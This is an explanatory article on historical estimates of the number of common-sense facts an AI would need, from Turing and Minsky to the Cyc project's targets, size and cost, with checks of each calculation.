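# Estimates of how many common-sense facts a human-level AI would need

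## What counts as a common-sense fact, and why researchers counted them

Common-sense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows and therefore rarely writes down, such as the fact that you can pull something with a string but not push it. From the 1960s on, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) held that a machine could match human common sense if people gave it enough of these facts, and they estimated how many it would need. Their estimates range from about a hundred thousand to hundreds of millions. A small team could write down a hundred thousand facts in a few years, but hundreds of millions would take one person thousands of years.

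Most of the estimates come from two people. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought there were few enough common-sense facts to write down. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write them down by hand.

### What a reader adds to one sentence

Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, listed twenty things that a reader infers from the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips." Minsky (2005), in *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, retold most of the list and added that Fred is hungry. The reader infers that "he" means Fred, not the waiter, and that the chips are potato chips, not wood chips. Fred is a customer in a restaurant, and the waiter is at work there. They are a few feet apart and speak the same language. Fred expects a single portion (Lenat allows between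 five and 25 chips) within the next few minutes, and he will start eating soon after it comes. The scene takes place after 1853, the year Lenat gives for the invention of the potato chip.

Lenat ended his list with "Etc.", but he could have kept adding conclusions indefinitely, such as that Fred has a mouth and is probably wearing clothes. Hardly anyone has such conclusions stored in memory. A reader who has never heard of Fred works out that he is old enough to talk from the more general fact that small babies cannot. The general facts are the ones worth counting, because a modest number of them yields any number of conclusions about Fred.

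Lenat counted a statement as common sense if practically everyone assumes it, even if it isn't strictly true. "Every animal has two parents" qualifies, although a biologist could name exceptions. This test ties the collection to a time and a place. Lenat described the stock of knowledge for "modern America", including famous songs, household chemistry and the weather as well as everyday physics.

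Because people agree on these facts, they don't write them down. In Minsky's example, a children's story, Mary is invited to Jack's party, wonders whether he would like a kite, and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. The story leaves out the facts that guests bring presents, presents cost money and coins rattle. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave other examples, such as that people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He wrote that telling another adult any of this would probably confuse or insult them. Since nobody could look the facts up and count them, anyone who wanted a total had to estimate it.

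### The units

The estimates came in different units, and much of the apparent disagreement between them starts there.

Some estimates start from a person's vocabulary, which is fairly easy to sample. But one word may have several meanings (a bank can hold money or border a river), and knowing a word usually means knowing many things about what it names.

A knowledge base is a store of statements written in a formal language that a program can reason with. A concept is one named thing, kind or relation in a knowledge base, such as "horse" or the relation of being part of something. In the early Cyc papers, each concept is a "frame", a record with labelled slots for its properties.

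A link joins two concepts. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) shows a small taxonomy of animals in which one link represents the fact that dogs are mammals and another the fact that mammals are furry. A program that follows these links can infer that dogs are furry, and that Lassie is too, without anyone entering either statement.

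An assertion is one statement entered in a knowledge base, whether a single fact or a general rule. In Cyc, each assertion has one intended meaning, a truth value and a context in which it holds, according to the project's glossary entry *Assertion*. A rule is an assertion that covers many cases and is usually true by default, with exceptions. For example, cats have four legs, except those that have lost one. People did not always distinguish "rule" from "assertion". Lenat used his own quotation marks around "rules" when he recalled Cyc's size in 1989 as more than 100,000 "rules".

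A bit, or binary digit, is a single 1 or 0. Bits measure the amount of storage used, regardless of what is stored. The sentence "A horse has one head" takes 160 bits at eight bits per character, and would take fewer with a more compact encoding.

How far apart these counts can drift is easiest to see with something small. Davis and Marcus discuss the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer finds the severed head of his horse in his bed. Viewers grasp the threat at once, and to do so they need, among much else, some very dull knowledge about horses' heads. Suppose a knowledge base has six statements on the subject: a horse has a head; it has only one; its eyes are in its head; its mouth is in its head; a horse dies if someone cuts its head off; and the head does not grow back. That makes six assertions. The concepts number eight: horse, head, eye, mouth, being part of, cutting off,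 dying and growing back. (Numbers and the relation "is a kind of" come free, as parts of the language.)

If the builder then adds cows, dogs and cats by writing out the six statements again for each animal, the knowledge base grows to 24 assertions and 11 concepts. The builder could instead add the concept "mammal", state the six facts once about mammals, and add four assertions that horses, cows, dogs and cats are mammals. That makes ten assertions and 12 concepts, and a program can still draw the same 24 conclusions. The size of the same body of knowledge is therefore 24 or ten if measured in assertions, and 11 or 12 if measured in concepts. A fifth animal would add six assertions under the first method and one under the second.

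The number of facts in a text depends on what is counted as one, as the builders of Cyc found in practice. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) started with a three-sentence encyclopedia entry on coke, the fuel, and turned it into one frame with seven slots of information. They then needed dozens more frames for the kinds of slot and the concepts in them. After that came the things the entry took for granted, such as that an industrial process has to produce something worth more than what goes into it. The entry could be counted as one article, seven facts or several dozen concepts. When they encoded irrigation, by contrast, they moved nearly everything they had written up to the general concept of transporting, so that it could also apply to rain.

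A decade later Lenat reported that the same knowledge base, Cyc, held about 100,000 concepts and about a million assertions. Comparing his count of concepts with another researcher's count of assertions would therefore introduce a tenfold error. He thought neither figure meant much as a precise number. Cyc held about a thousand occupations, and a single assertion that different occupations seldom go together saved the staff from entering another million such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Whether any unit would give a stable count is also disputed. In a *Nautilus* article excerpted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, David Auerbach attributes a figure of 100 million assertions to Lenat. That figure is not directly comparable with Minsky's "few dozen millions" of items.

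### Why anyone wanted a number

The demand for a figure came largely from work on expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s meant to reproduce a specialist's skill in one narrow field. They often did this well, but they were brittle, meaning that they failed on cases their builders had not foreseen. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, who had been arguing for programs with common sense since 1958, used the medical program MYCIN as his example of this in a lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984).

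MYCIN advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Each of its rules paired a pattern with an action, which the program carried out if the facts about the patient matched the pattern. Within its field it scored on a par with specialists. But it had entries for bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics and none for death, and nothing in it dealt with fluid loss. When a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before then.

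*Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), written at the company that took over Cyc, repeats two more cases. A skin-disease program diagnosed measles when given answers about the reddish-brown spots on a 1969 Chevrolet. Another program approved a car loan for an 18-year-old who said he had held the same job for twenty years. These are anecdotes from people with a solution to offer. McCarthy was more careful about his own example. He said that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided the user had some, and that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea too.

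Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd thought that patching each rule as it failed would never catch up with the exceptions. In their example, a doctor asks "Do you have X?", and if the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has X. When a patient lies, somebody adds "unless the patient might lie about X" and then has to list the things people lie about, which change with customs. Their alternative was to connect the rule to general knowledge about conversation and memory. Asking is a kind of communicating, which works only if the listener understands and both sides want the exchange, and answering from memory works only if the memory is accurate. The program could derive the exceptions from the ways these conditions can fail, such as the patient misunderstanding the question, not wanting to tell, or misremembering. Nobody would have to think of the exceptions in advance, and the same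 few facts about communication could be used in a program for bank loans.

McCarthy made a related criticism of rules that pair a pattern with an action. His example, in the *Common Sense Knowledge* part of his lecture, was the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why the dog barked when an intruder stepped on the gravel. A rule of MYCIN's type ties a fact to one procedure. In *What Is Common Sense?*, he also doubted that anyone could draw a firm line between knowledge and reasoning, since one programmer can build in as a method what another states as a fact. This makes facts harder to count, but it did not weaken the case for having a great many of them.

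If the cure for brittleness is more knowledge, researchers need to know how much more. Panton and colleagues put "How much does a system need to know in order to be useful?" first among the questions the Cyc team faced at the start, and the team expected to enter at least a million facts. The figure mattered because knowledge engineering, the work of putting human knowledge into a knowledge base by hand, takes a lot of labour. Lenat and his co-authors had named labour, along with brittleness, as one of the two great limits on building large programs.

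A project needs an estimate of the number of facts to work out how long entering them will take. Suppose one person can formulate, enter and check a fact every ten minutes, working eight hours a day, 250 days a year. That person would complete 12,000 facts a year, so 100,000 facts would take a little over eight person-years, and 200 million would take nearly 17,000. Dividing by the number of staff gives a completion date that a funder can consider. The ten-minute figure is only an illustration, and the real rate depends on how much thought each fact needs.

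### Turing's sixty workers

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first calculation of this kind near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), before expert systems or the name "artificial intelligence" existed. That paper proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ran from 10 billion to a million billion binary digits. He leaned towards the lower values and supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction, with most of the rest holding visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play of the imitation game needed more than a billion digits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he gave the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia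 Britannica* as two billion. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

The multiplication is correct if the workers write every day of the year: 60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years is 1.095 billion digits. At 250 working days a year, the total falls to 750 million, a quarter short of a billion. His scheme would take 3,000 person-years, surprisingly close to the effort later spent on Cyc. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts that effort at 2,000 person-years and judges that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity.

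The resemblance does not mean much. Turing's billion bits was a guess at an upper limit, and he derived it from the brain without listing anything a player of the game would have to know. It also covers storage for both facts and programs. A billion bits would hold about six million sentences like "A horse has one head", at 160 bits each, with no room left for a program to use them.

Turing wanted a faster alternative to hiring the sixty workers. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he wrote, and he proposed a program that would simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, which people would then educate. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. Teaching it might take about as much work as teaching a human child. Experimenters would try one such "child machine", see how well it learned,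 and try another. In one version he considered, the machine would have a complete system of logic built in and a store filled mostly with definitions and propositions, much like a later knowledge base, but it would acquire the contents through teaching. He had already built a simple child machine and taught it a few things by reward and punishment, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

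## Minsky's case that the number is small enough to write down

Minsky estimated the size of common-sense knowledge several times between 1968 and 2005. Each time, he multiplied a few rough numbers and argued that the total was smaller than people supposed.

Minsky first gave figures in the introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a collection he edited of dissertations and articles on early AI. It included work on programs that took in English and a version of McCarthy's 1958 paper on programs with common sense. Minsky estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in everyday situations, and a million for very great intelligence. He wrote that readers who doubted his argument could multiply both figures by ten. At ten minutes each, writing down even ten million facts would take only about 830 person-years, or roughly 40 people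 working for two decades.

### From words to realms

By 2000 Minsky was putting the number in the millions. In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (2000), a magazine article for computer scientists, he wrote that a child might know 10,000 words, each linked to hundreds of other pieces of knowledge. He also suggested that perhaps a thousand of the most common words link to thousands of concepts each. Either calculation gives a few million (for example, 10,000 × 300 or 1,000 × 3,000). His string example implies a smaller total, though. He wrote that any child knows dozens of things people can do with a string, and 50 facts for each of 10,000 words makes only half a million.

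He went on to say that language is just one large ability, and that vision, hearing, touch, handling objects and dealing with people must each need about as much knowledge. He did not add up these amounts in that article.

In the 2005 draft of *The Emotion Machine*, published as a book in 2006, Minsky supposed that a person knows thousands of words, each linked to as many as a thousand others, and hundreds of uses and properties for each of thousands of common objects. He also allowed for thousands of facts about each of the ten or more people someone knows best, hundreds about each of a hundred or more others, and tens about each of up to a thousand acquaintances. He concluded that someone might know about a million things in each important "realm" of thought. Most people could easily think of a dozen realms but would struggle to think of a hundred, which puts the total between 12 million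 and 100 million. Minsky settled on "a few dozen millions".

Minsky's social figures do not add up to a million. Their lowest reading is 30,000 (1,000 × 10, plus 100 × 100, plus 10 × 1,000). Tripling every number except the thousand acquaintances, which he gave as a maximum, yields 210,000. Most of these are not common-sense facts, since only a person's own circle knows them. Earlier in the same chapter, Minsky classed the characteristics of one's acquaintances as personal knowledge, separate from what "everyone knows". A machine would need the general facts about how people behave, and he gave no count of those.

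The number of realms is even less certain. For a short story about a telephone call, Minsky listed ten, including who owns what, how conversations go and how a receiver feels in the hand. He remarked that it would be easy to lengthen the list but hard to distinguish its members clearly. If realms overlap, allowing a million facts for each counts some facts twice. His sentence "Charles gave Joan the book" describes a movement in the physical realm, a possible kindness in the social realm and a change of control in the realm of ownership. He did not say whether understanding it takes one item or three. Some realms also include knowledge that nobody could write down as statements. Minsky placed much of what a person knows about gripping a telephone in the spinal cord and cerebellum, where it is mostly inaccessible to conscious thought.

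Other parts of the chapter would raise the total. Minsky thought a piece of knowledge was useless without links to the goals it might serve. It might also need links to its side effects, exceptions, source and the people likely to know it. If each of 36 million items had ten such links, and each link counted as an item, the total would pass 360 million.

Minsky says in a note that he adapted the discussion from his 1968 introduction. His new figure, thirty-six million, is 360 times his original requirement for sensible behaviour, 36 times his requirement for great intelligence, and more than three times the ten million he had offered to doubters. He was still multiplying guesses, but he used larger ones, and his note gives no reason for the increase.

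### The check against human memory

Minsky's one piece of outside evidence was a limit on how fast people can learn. The psychologist Thomas Landauer concluded in 1986 that over any extended period none of his subjects could take in more than about two bits a second, whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. According to the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, whose summary Minsky cites, Landauer had people read text, look at pictures and listen to words and short passages of music. He tested them minutes to days later, often with multiple-choice questions that someone with only a vague memory could get right.

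Minsky calculated that a person who learned two bits a second for a lifetime would memorise no more than 4 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. This estimate is high, because reaching it would take 63 years of learning day and night. Landauer's own estimates, which also allowed for forgetting, were closer to 1 billion bits.

Even people with extraordinary memories seem to stay within the limit. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man for almost thirty years who could repeat long series of words or numbers, in one case fifteen years after hearing them. But the man needed a pause of three to four seconds between items. Minsky cites an estimate that ordinary text carries about six bits of information per word, so the man was taking in 1.5 to 2 bits a second. Minsky points out that people have memorised a whole book, usually a religious one, but nobody has shown that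 they memorised a hundred.

Dividing 4,000 million bits among 36 million items leaves about 111 bits for each, or some 18 words of ordinary text. At that rate, "A horse has one head" needs 30 bits rather than the 160 it took at eight bits per character, because a reader can predict most of the letters. On these figures, a few dozen million items fit comfortably into a human memory.

The fit is much tighter for a young adult, who already has common sense. Twenty-one years contain about 184,000 hours, which at two bits a second gives 1.3 billion bits, or 37 bits per item. That is about six words, and it leaves nothing for faces, tunes or the person's own past. In his 2000 article, Minsky had put the limit at about one bit every two seconds, a quarter of the later rate. A 21-year-old would then have nine bits per item, or about a word and a half. Thirty-six million separate facts would not fit,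 though they might if most overlapped so much that each added little new information.

Landauer's rate can therefore rule out very high totals but does not support any particular lower one. It also covers only what people learn. Minsky believed that babies are born with intricate machinery for learning and representing knowledge, and someone building a machine would have to supply that as well. He imagined a student objecting that sensory and motor skills might need far more information than higher-level knowledge does. He answered that nobody had a good way to measure such things, but that no solid evidence showed anyone exceeding Landauer's limit.

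### Four ways to reach a million

Minsky's guesses also contributed to the best-known agreement on a figure. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, argued that a knowledge base of under a million frames would be enough for a significant gain in performance, because "That's about all that people know!" They cited three "recent independent estimates" of about a million concepts. A later account of the paper's expanded 1991 version adds a fourth, based on brain cells, and credits the encyclopedia estimate to the computer scientist Alan Kay. The last column of the table shows the effect of changing one input.

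| Basis | Inputs | Concepts | With one input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 30,000 articles × 30 concepts | 900,000 | 63,000 if later articles reuse concepts |
| Dictionary | 200,000 words × a few languages | 600,000 to 1 million | 200,000 for one language |
| Memory | 200,000 hours × 4 entries | 800,000 | 490,000 for waking hours only |
| Brain cells | Square root of 1 trillion | 1 million | 290,000 for 86 billion neurons |

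The encyclopedia estimate assumes that every article brings in 30 concepts that no other article has used. But in 1985 Lenat and his colleagues had expected that most of the concepts would be in place after the first few thousand articles, and that every ten articles after that would need only about one new frame. If the first 2,000 articles take 30 frames each and the other 28,000 take one frame for every ten articles, the total is about 63,000 frames.

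The dictionary figure came from Japan's Electronic Dictionary Research project, which allowed one frame per word in each of a few languages. Reaching a million frames takes five languages. But a person who speaks only one language also has common sense, and the English and Japanese words for "dog" mostly share a concept. One language gives 200,000 frames, or more if each meaning of a word counts separately.

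For the memory estimate, Minsky supposed that a person stores four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum put the time from birth to 21 at 200,000 hours, which later accounts call waking hours. The actual total is about 184,000 hours, of which only about 123,000 are waking. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of memories stored per hour. To reach Minsky's later figure of 36 million items by 21, a person would have to store nearly 200 an hour, even while asleep. A frame can hold several facts, which would account for some of the fiftyfold difference in rate, but probably not all of it.

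The brain-cell estimate assigns one cell to each possible inference between two concepts. A million concepts can form a trillion ordered pairs, so a trillion cells would correspond to a million concepts. A modern count of 86 billion neurons lowers the estimate to about 290,000 concepts. The cell count falls by a factor of twelve, but the number of concepts falls by less than a factor of four because it is the square root of the cell count. Nothing known about the brain justifies assigning one cell to each pair. In the 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum mentioned the trillion only as a consequence of having a million entries, so deriving the million from the trillion would be circular. They also called the calculation "clearly an over-simplification".

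They also reported that counting neurons and synapses, or the pixels in people's mental images, gave numbers much larger than a million. They set both methods aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories and psychologists disagreed about whether mental images are real. Those reasons are fair, but they apply equally to a guess of four memories an hour, which the paper kept.

In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, Lenat described where the estimate of a million came from. Early in 1984, as he remembered it, he brought about half a dozen people to Stanford, including Minsky, Kay and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, and asked how many pieces of common sense someone would have to write. He expected their answers to differ enormously, but they all estimated around a million.

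His account changes both the units and the inputs. The encyclopedia calculation starts from an article on grebes, a kind of waterbird, and counts the assertions needed to represent it, whereas the 1987 paper counted frames. The dictionary calculation multiplies the number of words a fluent speaker knows by the number of things to say about each. At Cyc's later ratio of ten assertions per concept, a million assertions would cover only about 100,000 concepts. The memory calculation allows one item every 30 seconds up to the age of ten. That gives 10.5 million items, or seven million if the child sleeps eight hours a day, but Lenat remembered the result as one million. He was speaking off the cuff 37 years later and may have misremembered the rate, but he changed it thirtyfold without noticing that the result was no longer a million.

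The agreement among these four estimates is weak evidence. If each of two inputs could be three times too high or too low, their product could be anywhere from a ninth of the stated figure to nine times as much. Independent estimates with such uncertain inputs should vary more than these do. The estimators were also answering the same question at the same meeting, and a million was a convenient answer, large enough to be credible and small enough to write by hand. Even an honest estimator who gets 50 million from a first guess at the inputs will look at them again, while one who gets a million will probably stop. Lenat said in the interview that everyone at the meeting had been too low by a factor of ten.

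In 1987 he and Feigenbaum had at least treated the million as something to test, by building the knowledge base and seeing how large it grew. They thought a machine could manage with 20 to 50 per cent of the full stock. They reasoned that it would need to know about 30 per cent of the concepts people use in comparisons to have a 30 per cent chance of recognising whichever one a speaker chose. This holds only if all the concepts are used equally often, which they acknowledged was quite possibly untrue.

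### Asking the public

In 1999 Minsky helped found Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab that collected facts from volunteers over the web. Push Singh, who led the work, gave its target in *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* (2002), an essay on the website KurzweilAI. He listed three ways to estimate how much common sense people have: the rate at which they form long-term memories, the number of words they know multiplied by what they know about each, and the storage capacity of their neurons. He wrote that several of these estimates came to roughly the same figure, "on the order of hundreds of millions", whereas fifteen years earlier the estimates from memory rates and word counts had both come to a million.

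Singh's figure is hard to reconcile with Landauer's limit. If Minsky's 4,000 million bits were divided among two hundred million items, each item would get 20 bits, or about three words. Singh took the number as a reason to change the method. Cyc had about 1.5 million pieces of knowledge after nearly two decades, and he believed that no single team could enter hundreds of millions. But every ordinary person has common sense, and over a hundred million people were on the web. If each contributed a single fact, he wrote, the problem would be solved. This assumes that they would contribute different facts.

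Volunteers wrote in plain English, because Singh doubted that many would learn a formal language. About 25 activities prompted them, some with sentences to complete ("A hammer is for ___") and others with a short story. After reading that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, a volunteer might type that people with colds sneeze, or that the doctor wore a stethoscope around his neck. The statement about sneezing is a general fact, but the one about the stethoscope is a conclusion about one doctor in one story, like the conclusions about Fred and his chips. A total that counts both overstates how much general knowledge the volunteers supplied.

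The collection was already somewhat useful at a small fraction of its target size. Singh described a search program that was given the query "my cat is sick" and used the facts that people want their pets to be healthy and that vets treat sick pets to look for a local vet. He noted that web search could tolerate mistakes that a medical program could not.

By January 2002, a little over a year after the site opened, more than 8,000 people had contributed about 375,000 statements, roughly a quarter as many as Cyc held. At that rate of about 47 statements each, collecting 200 million would take more than four million volunteers. By the time the project ended in 2016, more than 15,000 people had contributed over a million statements in English, about 0.5% of 200 million.

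## Lenat's case for entering the facts by hand, and what Cyc reached

Open Mind Common Sense tried to collect everything from people, whereas Lenat planned for his staff to enter only enough facts by hand for Cyc to start reading. Cyc would then learn the rest mostly on its own. He therefore most needed to know the break-even point, the size at which a knowledge base learns faster by reading than by hand entry.

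### Learning at the edge of what one knows

Lenat came to this view after writing two programs that stopped learning. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb, such as generalising any concept that has very few examples. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), but then got stuck on trivial arithmetic. Lenat concluded that it had used up its rules of thumb. His next program, EURISKO, could invent new ones. It helped him win tournaments of simulated space battles in 1981 and 1982, but it also stopped learning unless he kept intervening. Other researchers couldn't check much of this, because Lenat never released the code of either program, and Ritchie and Hanna complained in 1984 that his account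 of AM was too vague to reproduce.

Lenat thought people don't run out of ideas like this because they can borrow from everything else they know. In the 1985 plan for Cyc, he and his co-authors summed this up as "the more we know, the more we can learn". They took from Minsky the idea that people rarely learn something from scratch. People find something similar they already know and record the differences, which is how a child comes to ask whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car.

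Cyc's staff worked the same way and called it "copy and edit". To enter the concept of a patient, they could copy the entry for students, which already stated that students are people and receive a service. They then only had to change the service to medical care and add that something is wrong with a patient's health. A knowledge base of a few hundred entries seldom has anything close enough to copy, but a larger one is more likely to. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually find such matches itself. For example, if it contained an analogy between treating an infection and fighting a war, and a rule about sending infiltrators behind enemy lines, it could suggest looking for a medical equivalent.

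Reading depends on prior knowledge too. In his 1995 review of the project, Lenat compared "The box is in the pen" with "The pen is in the box". A reader who knows the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal pens can tell which kind of pen each sentence means. He also imagined translating into Japanese a sentence in which Mary pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so the translator has to know that the kettle heated the water. A program that had to acquire common sense by reading would therefore need some common sense before it could begin. "Learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", Lenat wrote, and he saw no way to start except to "prime the pump" by entering facts by hand.

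These examples show that knowledge helps a reader, but not that people have to write down the first stock of it, since children acquire theirs without anyone doing so. This is why Turing wanted to build a machine that learned like a child. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew of the idea and listed talking to a simulated infant, along with training a neural network from scratch, among the elegant shortcuts that researchers would naturally try first. They expected these to fail, leaving hand entry as the unattractive last resort.

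According to an article excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, Lenat estimated in 1983 that entering the facts by hand would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and he put his chance of success at only 10 to 20 per cent.

### Four hundred articles, then thirty thousand

The 1985 plan used a one-volume desk encyclopedia as a guide to what Cyc should know. A small team would first encode about 400 articles, each of a different type. Two articles were the same type if someone could easily produce the second by copying and editing the first. For example, the articles on lions and tigers were the same type, but those on cheese and cheesemaking were different types.

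For each article, the team would encode what it said, attach each fact to the most general concept for which it held, and write down what the author had assumed the reader knew. They would then do the same for those assumed facts. Lenat and his co-authors found that this process, which could in principle go on forever, soon ended in basic facts about physics, economics and human motives. The team would also write questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer, and add whatever knowledge Cyc lacked to answer them.

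From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 less specialised workers would then add the rest of the encyclopedia, about 30,000 articles, most of them a single paragraph long. Lenat and his co-authors estimated that this would take about 150 person-years if each worker added a paragraph a day, which implies 200 working days a year. Thirty people could finish in five years. The estimate left out the slower work on the first 400 articles, which the core team would do.

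The authors expected about 10,000 frames once the 400 types were in place, roughly half of them very general, common-sense concepts. They also expected the core team to enter the first 50 per cent of the common-sense knowledge at this stage. If those 5,000 concepts were half of the total, the plan implied only about 10,000 common-sense concepts, a hundredth of the million in Lenat and Feigenbaum's later estimate.

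The plan included a way to test whether the total number of common-sense facts was finite in practice. In the autumn of 1985 an average article still required dozens of new common-sense frames, and the authors were counting on that rate to fall to one for every ten articles. If it didn't, they wrote, that would be "an interesting finding about common sense". They would then need tools that let every worker add common-sense concepts, and perhaps a different way of organising the knowledge to stop it from exploding in size.

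This was a good test because a falling rate would have been evidence for a limit that nobody had to guess in advance. But neither Lenat's 1995 review nor Liu's later history of Cyc reports a result. By 1990 Lenat's team had decided to concentrate on what encyclopedias leave out, which Lenat called the white space around the print, instead of working through the articles, so there was no longer a rate per article to measure.

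The published totals are only a rough substitute. If Cyc had been running out of new concepts while still gaining facts, the number of assertions per concept should have risen. It was about 20 in 1990 (a million assertions and 50,000 concepts), about ten in 1995, and still about ten in 2005, when Cyc had just over two million assertions about some 200,000 things and kinds of thing. These ratios show no sign that new concepts were running out, but they are inconclusive. The team switched to a new formal language around 1990, so the earliest ratio is hard to compare with the later ones, and by 2005 Cyc held many specialised concepts and named individuals that have nothing to do with common sense.

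### The moving break-even point

Around 1989, Lenat wrote that Cyc had about half a million entries. He expected five million by the middle of 1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, when letting Cyc learn mostly by itself and from online texts would become cheaper. The midterm report that he and R. V. Guha published in 1990 still gave 1995 as the date for this shift. In another 1990 article, *Cyc: Toward Programs with Common Sense*, Lenat and his colleagues planned a knowledge base on the order of 100 million axioms, their word for hand-entered assertions. The journalist Paul Wallich reported in 1991 that Lenat hoped to reach a break-even point of about ten million facts in 1994 or 1995.

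| Date | Target | Unit | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000, the whole encyclopedia | Articles | About 1993 | Lenat |
| About 1989 | 50 million, to start learning mostly alone | Entries | End of 1994 | Lenat |
| 1990 | Enough to start learning by reading | No figure | 1995 | Lenat and Guha |
| 1990 | 100 million, the whole knowledge base | Axioms | None given | Lenat |
| 1991 | 10 million, to break even | Facts | 1994 or 1995 | Wallich |
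| 1995 | 1 million, to start reading and learning | Axioms | Mid-1990s | Lenat |
| 2001 | 100 million, as much as a typical person | Assertions | 2007 | Thompson |
| 2015 | About 16 million, to finish priming | Assertions | Nearly reached | Lenat |

In 1995 Cyc had about a million assertions, no more than in 1990. This was a tenth of the break-even figure reported in 1991 and a fiftieth of what Lenat had forecast for the end of 1994. Part of the reason the count had not grown was that the team had moved from frames to a language based on formal logic and re-entered its knowledge. Frames could not easily express a relation among three things, such as Austin lying between Dallas and San Antonio, or a belief about somebody else's wishes. Lenat's review described a million hand-made axioms as the critical mass that he and Mary Shepherd had set out to create in 1984. By that standard Cyc was ready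 to begin reading, and Lenat wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high".

Six years later, when Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions, Lenat drew a graph of its progress for the journalist Clive Thompson. The line rose gently from 1985 to 2000, then steeply as the public joined in. He expected ten million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc. In 2005 it released an online game in which players marked statements as true, false or meaningless. Liu found no figure for what the game collected. Also in 2005, Cyc's builders wrote that comprehensive common sense would require substantially more than the two million assertions they had. David Auerbach, in the *Nautilus* article excerpted by Afflictor, put the total at five million assertions after more than 25 years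 of work.

In 2015 Lenat said that the pump was 95 per cent primed, with 15 million assertions, which implies that priming it fully would take just under 16 million. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and explained that most of what remained to be added belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. By 2017 Cyc had about 24 million assertions, well past the total implied in 2015 and more than twice the 1991 break-even point.

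In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, Lenat reported that software had sped up the entry of knowledge into Cyc, but that a person still checked every axiom before it went in. The checker had to decide whether the axiom was correct and general enough, and which context it belonged in.

Cyc's knowledge did help with some of this work. By 2006 the team had a program that searched for facts, translated them into Cyc's language and tested them against the facts already in Cyc. Human reviewers judged about half of its sentences correct. Three years later, Sarjant and colleagues enlarged the common-sense part of ResearchCyc, a version available to researchers, by 30 per cent, using simple methods to guess at new facts and using Cyc to reject guesses that didn't fit. If checking two sentences is quicker than writing one, entry by machine may have taken no more work than entry by hand for some kinds of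 fact. But Lenat had predicted that each addition would make the next one easier until Cyc no longer needed its staff, and nobody has published evidence of that.

### What the thirty million assertions contain

Guinness World Records' *Largest expert system* lists Cyc with more than 30 million rules as of January 2022. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives about the same number of assertions and puts the project's total at $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is several times what Lenat estimated in 1983, and it took nearly twice as many years.

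| Year | Assertions | Effort or cost to date |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 million | Not given |
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 person-years |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | $60 million |
| 2005 | Over 2 million | Not given |
| 2015 | 15 million | Not given |
| 2017 | 24 million | 2,000 person-years |
| 2022 | 30 million | $200 million |

Cyc's assertions cost about $40 each up to 2002. The next 28.5 million, which made up most of the total, cost another $140 million, or about $5 each. Lenat's pump would explain this fall, but so would a change in what the staff were entering. Liu points out that business rules a client has already written down are much easier to formalise than the unstated differences between a fruit and a vegetable.

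Lenat's own estimate of the labour supports the second explanation. He said that one rule took about 80 minutes, including questioning people beforehand and testing and debugging afterwards. At that rate, two thousand person-years, or about four million hours, would be enough for three million rules if the staff did nothing else, so at least 27 million of the 30 million assertions must have taken less time. The number of 80-minute rules is probably well below three million, because the staff also wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs and worked on contracts for clients. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

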